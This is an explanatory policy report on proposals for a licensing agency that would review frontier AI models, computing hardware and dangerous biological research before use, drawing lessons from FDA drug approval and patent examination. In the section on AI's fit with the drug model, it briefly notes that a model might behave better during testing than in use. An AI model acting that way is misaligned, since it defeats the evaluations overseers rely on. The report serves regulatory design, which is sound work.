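# Designing an Agency to Review Dangerous AI, Computing Hardware, and Biological and Chemical Research Before Use

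## The proposal and where it comes from

Companies and laboratories would need the proposed agency's permission before they built, used or released certain AI models, computing hardware, or biological and chemical work. Supporters argue that the threat of a lawsuit is not enough to prevent some kinds of harm. When a ladder collapses, the injured person can sue, and the prospect of paying damages keeps most manufacturers careful. That threat does little about an engineered virus that has begun to spread or an AI model that thousands of people have copied, because the damage could exceed everything the responsible firm owns and nobody can recall the virus or the model. Supporters therefore want to require permission in advance for products and experiments that could do this sort of harm.

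Requiring permission before use has a drawback, because a reviewer can mistakenly refuse something acceptable as well as approve something dangerous. The victims of a wrong approval are usually easy to find, but people who would have gained from a refused product may never learn that it existed.

### What counts as approval

People in this debate use "licensing" to mean several very different requirements on companies. The strictest is approval regulation, which Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* defines as a required minimum of experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on those experiments. New medicines are the familiar example. The maker runs the trials, submits the results, and cannot sell the drug until the regulator approves it.

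A licence is government permission to carry on an activity or sell a product, whether or not anything is tested first. A bar needs one to sell spirits, but officials don't test the spirits. Registration is weaker, because it only requires people to tell the government what they are doing, not to wait for an answer. Anyone who opens a café in England must register it with the local council, which cannot refuse. Conformity assessment is a check, by the maker or an accredited body, that a product meets published standards before it goes on sale. A kettle sold in the European Union bears the CE mark because its manufacturer has checked it against safety requirements and signed a declaration that it meets them.

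The kettle system works because engineers know how kettles fail and have written this knowledge down. Approval regulation can work with less knowledge, since a regulator can refuse approval because of a result that no standard covers. People who worry about new hazards like this discretion, but it is also what critics of the idea fear most. Carpenter and Ezell themselves doubt that drug-style approval, applied simplistically, would suit frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time).

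The usual models for such an agency are drug regulators and patent offices. A drug regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), requires tests of a product and can keep it off the market if the results are not good enough. A patent office checks an inventor's written application against a legal standard and normally does no testing itself.

### Why software, chips and laboratory work go together

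AI models, processors and virus samples are all dual-use, meaning that the same object can serve civilian or harmful ends, and an inspector often cannot tell which by looking at it. A model that finds a security flaw for a bank can find the same flaw for a thief. The chips that train such a model could also run a weather forecast. Experiments on how a virus enters human cells help vaccine designers, but they could also help someone trying to make the virus enter more easily.

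AI, computing hardware, and laboratory research can also be connected. For example, a developer trains a model on a large stock of chips, the model helps someone plan or fix an experiment, and a laboratory carries it out. A government could intervene at any of these points, and each has its own advantages and difficulties. Chips are physical goods that an inspector can count. A model is a file that is easy to copy once it has left the developer's systems. Laboratory work needs materials and equipment, but many laboratories have them.

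In June 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, proposed a plan in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that includes part of this chain. The plan would use the amount of computing that went into a model to decide whether it must be tested, and testers would look for four dangers, including biological weapons.

The same essay contains a good argument against treating the fields alike. For sciences that AI speeds up, especially medicine, Amodei worries more about regulators holding back useful work than about regulators missing a risk. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in both America and Europe, and he expects the number of AI-designed candidates to overwhelm it. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept computer predictions in place of some animal studies and some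 trial participants. So he asks for a new gate for AI models, meaning a point in development that nobody may pass without permission, and a less restrictive one for the medicines those models help to design. The two requests are compatible only if an agency can separate the small part of biology that could cause mass harm from the rest, because treating every biological experiment as a suspected weapon would hold back useful work, as Amodei fears.

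### The idea up to 2023

Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, worked out an early version in detail in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016). He began with why advance review of AI would be hard. Developers might need little physical infrastructure, so a regulator could miss them. Separate groups might build components without coordinating, and the people on one project might live in many countries. Outsiders might be unable to detect a harmful feature even in the finished system. He was no more hopeful about after-the-fact law. An autonomous system can do things its designers did not foresee, and its owners, or everyone, may lose control of it, which could make such law ineffective where the risk is catastrophic.

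Scherer proposed dividing the work among three institutions. A legislature would set the guiding principles, a new agency would write the detailed rules and certify AI systems, and courts would assign responsibility once a system had caused harm. Makers and operators of certified systems would have limited liability, while those of uncertified systems would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm even if they had not been careless.

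An uncertified system could therefore still go on sale, at its maker's risk. In the terms used above, this is neither approval regulation nor a compulsory licence. It also fits poorly with Scherer's own view that after-the-fact law might fail when the damage is large enough to bankrupt the company. Strict liability makes a company pay only after the damage is done, and the amount it owes stops mattering once it is bankrupt, so his scheme suits a self-driving car much better than a pathogen.

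The slogan came a year later, from Andrew Tutt's article "An FDA for Algorithms" (2017). Tutt likened complex drugs to "black-box algorithms", whose workings an outsider cannot inspect, in a passage reproduced in a study of the idea by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. He also drew a political lesson from the FDA, which met steep resistance at every stage but became a fixture because it could respond to health crises and prevent them. Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell, who made a similar proposal, added that not all code needs the same scrutiny. They wanted trigger points for review, much as the FDA has strong powers over pharmaceuticals and weak ones over food supplements.

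Tutt and Scherer wanted a regulator that would let good products through. But by 2022, some people who feared that advanced AI would kill everyone had begun to recommend an agency because they wanted delay and regulators are slow.

The proposal reached the US Senate on 16 May 2023, at a judiciary subcommittee hearing. Gary Marcus, a researcher turned critic of the industry, told senators that the government should license AI much as the FDA approves drugs. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar request. In testimony that AI Now quotes, he called for an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

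Reason's *OpenAI Chief Sam Altman Wants an FDA-Style Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published the same day, also records the disagreements. Christina Montgomery of IBM pointed out that existing law already covered many of the harms discussed, such as discrimination in hiring. Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, worried that a few large companies would end up controlling the technology. Altman replied that only a few could afford to train such models anyway, and that a handful of firms would be easier for an agency to watch. If he was right, Scherer's fear of developers too small to notice matters less at the frontier, though it still applies to smaller systems. Marcus saw a danger in having so few firms, because large ones can pay for compliance and small ones cannot, so the rules might protect the incumbents. He called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes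 to serve the firms it oversees.

Reason, a libertarian magazine, opposed the whole idea. It argued that drugs take 12 to 15 years to get from the laboratory to patients because of the FDA, and that slow approval kills more people than quick approval followed by an occasional withdrawal. The first claim overstates the FDA's role, because those years include research that a company would have to do even without a regulator. The second claim is more serious, but it depends on being able to withdraw the product. A regulator can do that with a bad drug by pulling it from pharmacies, but not with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for anyone to run and change.

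The argument over licensing continued after the hearing. "Frontier AI Regulation", by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, discussed requiring a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely and potentially also to develop one, which would mean getting approval before training. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson called licensing a recipe for "technological stagnation". AI Now favoured the idea of making companies vet their systems before public release, but warned that approval could become "check-box certification" and draw attention away from powers that agencies already held.

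### The turn of 2026

Anthropic had previously campaigned for export controls on chips and for data on AI's effects on jobs. To regulate the models themselves, it had campaigned for transparency laws that would require developers to publish their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. Amodei says Anthropic went no further because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have required pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He changed his mind in the months after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit flaws in software.

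In the essay, which Turan (2026) dates to 10 June, Amodei compares AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs and models his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model or reverse its release. Amodei would limit that power to these four risks and add protections against political favouritism. He acknowledges that later systems may be more like weapons-grade nuclear material than aircraft, and that stricter rules might then be necessary.

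Amodei knows how frontier companies test their models. He also runs a company that could afford to comply, so Marcus's 2023 warning applies to this proposal as much as to Altman's.

The White House had already declined to go this far. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary review, and a clause quoted in Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) rules out using the order as authority for mandatory licensing. Officials had been making loose comparisons to drug regulation. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, likened the planned framework to the FDA that spring, but *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026) pointed out that the leaked draft did not require companies to submit anything.

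On 3 July, Sriram Krishnan, then the outgoing White House adviser on AI, ruled out a central agency on the administration's behalf. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times, as reported in PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). He said a company would need a team of lawyers before it could release a model, and that the agency would put "sand in the gears" of progress. The Financial Times also reported that, only weeks earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of Mythos and had paused an OpenAI launch. The government was stopping particular models while refusing to set up a standing procedure for doing so. Krishnan's complaint about red tape is a fair one against a slow agency, but companies also need lawyers when the government intervenes case by case, and those lawyers have fewer published rules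 to work from.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work underlying modern AI, revived the drug comparison on a podcast in October, Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* reports. He said a company can't simply invent a drug and sell it but has to "convince the FDA," which takes about a billion dollars' worth of work. He thought a similar requirement was "the very least we should have for AI".

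Hinton and Amodei would both let a government stop a release, but they differ on what happens when the evidence is unclear. Hinton puts the burden of proof on the company, so a developer that cannot show its model is safe does not release it. Amodei would make the tests compulsory, but in his list of proposals the government could block a release if it found the risk unacceptable. A model with ambiguous results might therefore fail under Hinton's rule and pass under Amodei's, and such results could be common with today's testing methods. Hinton's figure of a billion dollars is what it costs to persuade a drug regulator, so it should be used with some caution as a guide for AI. A comparable bill for AI would leave the field to the richest companies.

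### What the public wants

Americans favour some kind of control over AI by large margins that vary with the question. Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 US adults between 24 and 27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that a vast majority would require AI companies to meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development, and El Balad's *استطلاع*, an Arabic news report on the same poll, puts the figure at 86%. On the pace of development, 30% wanted to pause work on powerful systems while their safety was assessed, 47% wanted to slow it, 14% wanted to keep the present speed and 5% wanted to go faster. Yet 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the published results do not show which aim people would give up if they had to choose.

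"Independent safety benchmarks" could mean no more than an outside audit. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), the campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,000 adults a question closer to approval regulation, whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe before releasing them to the public". Of those surveyed, 76% said yes, 12% said no, and 12% were unsure. The wording puts the burden of proof on the companies, as Hinton does. However, it doesn't mention cost or delay, and few people object to requiring proof of safety when no drawbacks are mentioned.

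Support is lower in some surveys that make people choose between options. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, another group that campaigns for regulation, found that likely voters preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. A January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues found 52% in favour of an FDA-like regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance. Support has probably grown since then, but the questions differ too much to tell by how much.

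In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 80% of adults favoured letting the federal government block an AI system found to pose a risk. Respondents were less settled on who should generally have the final say if the government and a company disagreed about safety: 49% chose the government, 16% chose the company, and 35% were not sure.

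## How a drug regulator reviews a product

Convincing the FDA, the standard Hinton wants for AI, takes a company years, and the agency gets involved long before there is anything to sell. Suppose a company has a molecule that strengthens failing hearts in rats. Before giving it to volunteers, the company must file an Investigational New Drug application, which contains the animal results, how the company makes the drug, and a plan for each proposed study. The agency's reviewers then have 30 days to respond, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research. They can let the trial start or impose a clinical hold if, for instance, the risk to volunteers is unreasonable or the application contains too little information to judge it. Holds are rare, and reviewers more often send suggestions, which the company may ignore as long as the trial meets federal standards.

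Drug regulators therefore review a product before it is first given to people and again before it is sold. An AI agency that reviewed models only at release would copy only the second review.

### The trials

Human testing goes through three phases. The FDA's guide gives these typical figures:

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
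| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for early signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Establish whether patients benefit, and find rarer side effects | 25–30% |

Multiplied together, these rates mean that six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human trials get through all three phases. The FDA's percentages are rounded and undated, and published studies have generally found better odds in Phase 3, so the true share may be somewhat higher. If each phase starts as soon as the last one ends, the trials take about two to seven years.

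Most drugs that drop out of development are abandoned by their makers rather than refused by the FDA. This often happens after a disappointing trial, because the makers can see that the next one would probably fail too.

For decades the agency generally expected two convincing Phase 3 trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and the head of its biologics centre, Vinay Prasad, announced in a medical journal that one good trial plus confirmatory evidence would now be the default. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports their reasoning: a second trial adds little if both are poorly designed, and a single pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million. The change was smaller than it sounded, because Congress had removed any legal requirement for two trials in 1997, as Gibson Dunn's law firm briefing *One and Done*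 notes. A former commissioner, Robert Califf, also told Al-Faruque that more than half of approvals already rested on one trial and supporting evidence.

Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, objected more to the method. He wanted to know whom the two men had consulted and what data they had used, since they had published only a two-page opinion piece. Both men left the agency that spring, and some of its advice to developers of rare-disease drugs then changed again, according to BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*. A regulator with this much discretion can change the standard of proof while a company's trial is under way.

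### The application and the decision

If the heart drug does well, the company submits a New Drug Application. According to the FDA's *Step 4*, the application must include every study from the animal work onwards, a proposed label, safety updates and information on whether people might abuse the drug. For the fiscal year that began in October 2026, the fee is $4,600,753 when approval requires clinical data, and the company will also owe $416,857 a year for the product once it is on the market. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists these rates, along with exemptions for many rare-disease drugs and possible waivers for a small company's first application. On Makary and Prasad's figures, the application fee equals between 3% and 15% of the cost of one pivotal trial, so most of the expense of approval regulation comes from producing the evidence.

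Officials first take up to 60 days to check that an application is complete, and they can refuse to accept it. The FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, an agreement with industry that accompanies the user fees, commits the agency to act on 90% of applications for new molecules within ten months after this check. For priority drugs, which could treat a serious condition much better than existing ones, the target is six months. A major addition to the application can extend the deadline by three months.

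GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by Congress's audit office, found that the agency's review times largely matched these targets. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) puts the median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones, compared with an average of more than 29 months in 1992, when Congress introduced the fees. The Chamber, a business lobby that wants Congress to renew the fees, credits them for the improvement. A before-and-after comparison can't establish that by itself, but more reviewers and a published deadline could plausibly speed up reviews. WTTW's *FDA Will Drop Two-Study Requirement for New Drug Approvals* (2026) reported that Makary went further and offered one-month reviews for drugs that serve "national interests".

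A doctor and a statistician review the results from human trials, while a pharmacologist checks the animal studies. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for invented, altered or withheld data. If the evidence raises difficult questions, the agency may ask a committee of outside experts, which includes a patient representative and takes public comments. The team makes a recommendation and a senior official decides. If the agency does not approve the drug, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing the problems. The company can then answer with existing data, run another study, appeal or give up. The Chamber complains that the FDA sends too many of these letters about drugs it could eventually approve, often because of problems at the factory.

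Approval comes with a label, which describes the evidence and how best to use the drug. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use in a particular kind of patient, weighing the benefits against the harms for that use. A cancer drug can therefore be approved with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) recommends the same approach for AI, where policymakers have focused on harm and seldom asked whether a system works. Amodei's plan, too, tests only for dangers. Without evidence of benefit, a reviewer can't judge whether a risk is worth taking and has to rely on a fixed limit for acceptable risk.

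### After approval

Suppose the heart drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. A trial of 3,000 people would most likely produce no cases. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring the drug after approval. Doctors, insurers and companies report suspected harms, and the agency searches electronic health records for patterns that nobody has reported. It can order further (Phase 4) studies, change the label, or take the drug off the market.

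Companies are slow to complete the studies they commit to doing after approval. Carpenter and Ezell cite research by Moore and Furberg on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the makers had fulfilled 26 of their 85 study commitments, or 31%, and had submitted another eight for the agency to review. These approvals are old, and some studies may have needed more than five years, but the result fits the companies' incentives. A company earns nothing from a drug until the reviewer approves it. After approval, it loses little by delaying the studies, and the agency's main threat is to withdraw a medicine that patients already use. The AI Now Institute likewise concludes that the FDA's power is greatest before a drug goes on sale and drops sharply afterwards.

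Weak follow-up does the most damage when approval depends on later tests. Since 1992, an accelerated route has let companies win approval using surrogate endpoints, which are early signs of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, and run a confirmatory trial later, as BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* describes. An AI agency that gave provisional permission in exchange for promised tests would have the same trouble getting companies to complete them, and it couldn't threaten to recall an open-weight model.

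### Why tests and a veto work together

A government can require tests without having the power to veto a product. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report certain test results but not to get approval before proceeding. Carpenter and Ezell argue that tests and a veto strengthen each other. A reviewer who must decide whether to approve a product needs particular results, and so has a reason to check how the company ran the tests. The company has a reason to cooperate because it can't sell the product until the reviewer is satisfied.

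The veto also makes companies test more. Suppose the heart-drug company would stop testing and launch at a 60% chance that the drug works, but the FDA requires 95%. The company will then pay for more trials until the evidence reaches 95%, or until another trial would cost more than the company could expect to earn from it. These percentages are invented, but Carpenter and other researchers have built mathematical models on the same logic.

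In those models, the regulator sees every experiment. If it doesn't, more testing can mislead it. A company that ran ten trials and submitted only the luckiest would look more convincing than one that ran a single trial and reported the result. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that drug companies sometimes hold trial records that the regulator doesn't have. The problem could be much worse in AI, where a developer can rerun a test overnight without telling anyone.

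Drug companies also have a reason to maintain a good reputation with reviewers, which can improve their chances of future approvals and shorten the wait. The newest drugs make the most money, partly because of patents, so even a rich company depends on future approvals. The same incentive should apply to the largest AI developers, which also depend on replacing old products with new ones. It would do little to restrain a group that planned to publish one powerful open-weight model and never apply for anything again.

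### Medical devices and approval by similarity

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. Most Class II devices, such as infusion pumps, need a lighter form of permission called clearance. The riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, are in Class III and need full approval. According to *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), the evidence required for approval resembles that in a drug application, with laboratory and animal tests followed by clinical studies.

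Clearance usually follows the 510(k) route, named after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, which generally doesn't require a clinical trial. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from the regulatory professionals' society RAPS, lists the standard fee as $28,653, compared with $636,732 for full approval. A new device of low or moderate risk that has no equivalent on sale can take a middle route, called De Novo, for $191,020.

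The older device used for comparison may never have gone through a trial either, and small differences can add up over a chain of comparisons. Surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, implanted through the vagina, reached American patients through the 510(k) route from 2002. After thousands of reports of injuries and other complications, the FDA moved it to Class III in 2016 and required the evidence needed for full approval. In 2019, after the mesh had been on sale for 17 years, the FDA ordered the remaining manufacturers to stop selling it because they had not shown that it was safe and effective enough. One case can't establish how often clearance goes wrong, and a full trial for every new infusion pump would waste a lot of money.

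A similarity route would be attractive for AI because developers release many variants of the same model. It would suit a smaller version of an approved model, but would be much riskier for a successor with the same design and more training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train it), since the extra training may give the successor abilities the earlier model lacked.

### Which of the conditions hold for AI

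According to Carpenter and Ezell, drug approval works because the regulator can identify the product and the firm, measure the harms, and see both the testing and the development. They thought that policy or changes in the industry might later supply some of the conditions that AI lacks.

AI comes closest to the drug model in how easily an agency can identify the firms involved. The companies that train the largest models are well known, and Carpenter and Ezell suspect, as Altman did, that an agency works best when it has few firms to watch. But cheaper training could bring in many more developers. The firm that puts a model into a product may also not be the one that trained it, and may lack the knowledge or access to test it properly. With compulsory registration, the agency would at least know who these firms are.

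The assumption that a regulator can see development happening partly holds for AI. Selling a secret drug is difficult because insurers won't pay for a medicine that isn't on their lists. AI has no equivalent check, but training a frontier model takes a large data centre and a great deal of electricity, and a government could make data-centre operators report the biggest jobs. That rule wouldn't cover data centres abroad, and a dangerous model, unlike most bad drugs, could do harm far beyond the country that allowed it. Carpenter and Ezell offer one encouraging precedent. Europe long had looser drug rules than the United States, but it moved towards the stricter American standard.

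Testing is much less visible in AI than in medicine. A drug trial involves hospitals, outside statisticians and a drug already registered with the FDA, whereas an AI company can test a model on its own computers. Policy could fix much of this by requiring developers to announce tests in advance, keep complete records and admit inspectors. The agency would need enough staff to read all the announcements and records. Carpenter and Ezell note that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

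An AI model is harder to identify as a single product than a drug is. Every patient in a drug trial takes the same molecule, so researchers can combine results from thousands of people. An AI model changes when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools, and test results for one version may not apply to the next. The law can define what counts as a new model, much as it defines a new drug, and the FDA already approves some changes to medical software in advance. But a legal definition can't make old test results apply to a changed model. An unreleased model is also more dangerous than an abandoned drug, because someone could steal it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before a large training run.

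AI Now would apply FDA-style review mainly to finished applications, where the reviewer knows what the system is for. That makes sense for a tool that sorts hospital patients by urgency, but it works poorly against the dangers this proposal is meant to address, because the ability to help with a cyberattack or a pathogen comes from the general model on which an application is built.

AI most clearly fails the condition that harm can be measured. Drug reviewers know that many medicines damage the liver, how to detect the damage, and how to estimate its frequency. AI reviewers may be able to name a harm without being able to estimate its probability, and they may not have thought of other harms at all. Carpenter and Ezell compare adversarial testing of models to the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a large enough fall in house prices.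 A model might also behave better during testing than in use. Reviewers can measure some dangers more easily, for example by counting how often a model breaks into a practice network, but they have no comparable count for loss of human control.

The FDA also started without good measurements. Under a 1906 law, the federal government could act only against drugs already on sale. Congress required proof of safety before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine called elixir sulfanilamide killed more than a hundred people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. Testing methods improved as the agency's powers grew. Carpenter and Ezell think AI regulation could develop in a similar way, with officials using reporting rules and incident records to learn what to test for before they get the power to block a product. They acknowledge that the worst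 AI harms might be hard to recover from. For those harms, waiting until the tests are good enough could mean granting that power too late.

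## How a patent office examines an application

A patent examiner needs only the inventor's written application and earlier work to compare it with, not test results. Suppose an engineer invents a machine that makes custom DNA much faster than existing machines, and applies to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) for a patent. The machine could help a laboratory develop vaccines or help someone build a virus, but the examiner will normally consider neither use when deciding whether to grant the patent.

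### From filing to grant

The application has two main parts. The specification describes the machine and explains how to make and use it, while the claims define what the engineer wants to own. Contractors sort the application by technology, and it goes to an art unit, a group of about eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field. A supervisor then assigns it to one of them, largely at random.

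GAO's *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts* (2025) lists four main legal requirements that the examiner checks. The invention must be something the law allows people to patent, which rules out laws of nature and abstract ideas. It must be new, it must not be an obvious extension of what came before, and the application must describe it clearly. To judge whether the invention is new, the examiner looks for a single earlier patent or publication that covers all of it. Judging obviousness takes longer because the examiner has to piece together several documents and decide whether a skilled person would have combined them.

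The examiner's first reply, called an office action, usually rejects some or all of the claims. The engineer can narrow them or argue, and the examiner then issues what the office calls a final decision, though she can still pay for another round of examination, refile, or appeal to the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board and then to a federal court. Appeals are worth making, since the board completely reversed the examiner in 150 of the 443 it decided in February 2026 (USPTO, 2026). However, applicants presumably appeal only when they think they have a good case.

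If the examiner approves the claims and the engineer pays the fee, she gets a patent that lasts up to 20 years from the filing date. Competitors can still challenge it before the board or in court. GAO cites a study in which courts found about 40% of challenged patents invalid, but people seldom challenge a patent that looks solid, so the share of all patents that are invalid is probably lower.

The patent lets the engineer stop other people from making, using or selling her machine. It doesn't give her permission to sell it, and she could have sold it without a patent. Drug companies usually patent a molecule early in its development, years before the FDA decides whether anyone may sell it.

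A drug company must convince the FDA to approve its drug, but patent law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who can't explain why it fails has to grant the patent. According to *The Real-Time View* (Crouch, 2026), the patent office was allowing about 75% of applications.

### Twenty hours per application

In fiscal year 2024, the USPTO received about 527,000 new applications, granted about 365,000 patents and ended the year with 8,944 examiners. The office's director, Squires (2026), testified that by February applicants waited an average of 22.2 months for a first reply and 27.9 months for a final outcome. The backlog of unexamined applications fell from 837,928 in January 2025 to 776,995 by April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Patent Office Celebrates Progress on Backlog of Applications*, 2026).

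Applications spend most of that time in a queue. Examiners have an average of 20 hours for each application, and the search for earlier work can take half of those hours. The number of hours depends on the technology and the examiner's seniority. In GAO's example, the same examiner might get 16.6 hours for a fishing lure and 27.7 for satellite communications.

Examiners earn 1.25 points towards their targets for the first office action and at most half a point for each later step. Some applicants exploit this by filing vague claims and rewriting them after the first rejection, when the examiner has little time left. One examiner told GAO that four hours was not enough to re-examine an entirely new set of claims. Others complained that some applicants submit very long lists of earlier patents, knowing that nobody will read them all. The office's own checks for fiscal 2023 found that 84% of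 patents met all four requirements, so roughly one in six should not have been granted in that form.

*Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Lemley, 2001) defended the short reviews, which then averaged 18 hours. Lemley estimated that at most 2% of patents ever lead to a lawsuit and that fewer than 0.2% reach trial. Most of the others are never licensed, so a mistake in them does little damage. He concluded that society would do better to let courts examine the few patents that matter than to pay for a thorough review of every application.

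He had to guess how much difference more time would make. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), Frakes and Wasserman found a way to measure it. Each promotion reduces an examiner's hours per application by 10–15%. An examiner of AI inventions gets 45.1 hours at the lowest grade they studied and 23.4 at the highest. Supervisors assign applications largely at random, so a promoted examiner should receive applications about as good as before, and any change in the examiner's decisions probably comes from the promotion.

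Frakes and Wasserman followed almost 9,000 examiners through more than a million decisions. As examiners rose from the lowest grade to the highest, they searched less, rejected fewer applications for obviousness, and granted 10 to 19 percentage points more applications. The lower estimate also accounts for years of experience. The most senior examiners can approve their own work, which might explain part of the increase, but grant rates also rose after earlier promotions that didn't change how examiners' work was checked.

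The higher grant rate probably reflects more wrong approvals by hurried examiners, not just fewer refusals of good inventions. The researchers looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese offices, which use similar standards but spend more on each application. Patents granted by the highest-grade American examiners, who were the most hurried, were 7 percentage points less likely to succeed abroad than those granted by the lowest grade.

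Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, then used their measurements to replace Lemley's guesses about doubling examination time:

| Effect of doubling the time | Lemley's assumption | Frakes and Wasserman's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patents granted | 10% fewer | 27% fewer |
| Litigation costs | 10% lower | 44% lower |
| Applicants' legal fees | Doubled | No increase, possibly a saving |

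They calculated that the extra time would cost $660 million a year and save about $904 million. Fewer lawsuits and fewer challenges before the board account for $603 million of the savings, which is less than the cost. The other $301 million comes from an expected drop in applicants' legal fees. A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, questions whether longer examinations would mean fewer rounds of argument, and whether the office could hire enough examiners of the same quality. But the calculation leaves out the harm that bad patents do to customers and competitors, so the benefit could be larger.

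Time pressure affects the review of some inventions more than others. In *Investing in Ex Ante Regulation*, Frakes and Wasserman (2020) found that it led examiners to grant weaker patents on secondary features of drugs, such as how patients take them, but found no such effect for active ingredients. An active ingredient is precisely defined by its chemical structure, which makes it easier to search for earlier inventions. AI models have no such precise definition, so hurried reviewers might make more mistakes with them than with chemicals.

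Lemley's argument works for patents because a court can cancel a bad one before it does much harm. An epidemic caused by approved research couldn't be undone that way. But Lemley was right that an office shouldn't examine every application with equal care, and an agency reviewing dangerous technology would also need a quick way to pick out the few that need close examination.

### The security check inside the patent office

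Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the USPTO already screens every new patent application for risks to national security. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that this includes the provisional applications inventors file to reserve a date. If publishing a private invention might harm national security, the office shows the application to defence agencies. If one of them concludes that publication would cause harm, the office must issue a secrecy order. The difference between "might" and "would" is sensible because it lets the office refer doubtful cases but requires more certainty before it stops an inventor from publishing.

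If the engineer received an order, the office would withhold her patent and she could not disclose the invention until the government lifted the order. Robert Stoll, a former commissioner of patents, stated in a court declaration that this system involves a few dozen of the office's roughly 10,000 people, according to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025). The office needs so few of its staff for screening partly because the defence agencies make the difficult judgements.

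At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces the office's figures, shows that new orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024. The Navy accounted for 168 of those 356. *Your patent sucks*, a video transcript and not an official record, gives a more recent total of 6,543. Most orders cover inventions that the government helped pay for, and the 2024 figures show no new orders against private inventors.

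A secrecy order lasts up to a year, but the office must renew it whenever the agency that requested it declares that the national interest still requires it. Orders last longer during wars and declared national emergencies. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. In fiscal 2024 the government lifted only 40 orders, less than 1% of those in force when the year began, so renewal seems nearly automatic. Outsiders can't easily judge whether this is justified, because the government had not released its current criteria when the Federation of American Scientists reviewed the system in 2018. Orders against private inventors also raise free-speech questions.

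The law does offer compensation, under a section reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country*. Once the office tells the engineer that it would otherwise grant her patent, she can ask the agency that requested the secrecy order to pay for the damage the order caused and for any government use of her machine. If they can't agree, the agency can pay her up to 75% of what it considers fair, and she can sue for more. She might struggle to prove her loss, though, because secrecy would have kept her from finding customers.

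Congress went further for atomic weapons and banned patents on inventions that are useful only in such weapons. The ban is included in *Legislative Implementation of Flexibilities*, a collection from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The same provision requires anyone whose invention helps to produce or use nuclear material or atomic energy to report it to the government within 180 days, unless they describe it in a patent application by then.

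### A patent-style review of dangerous technology

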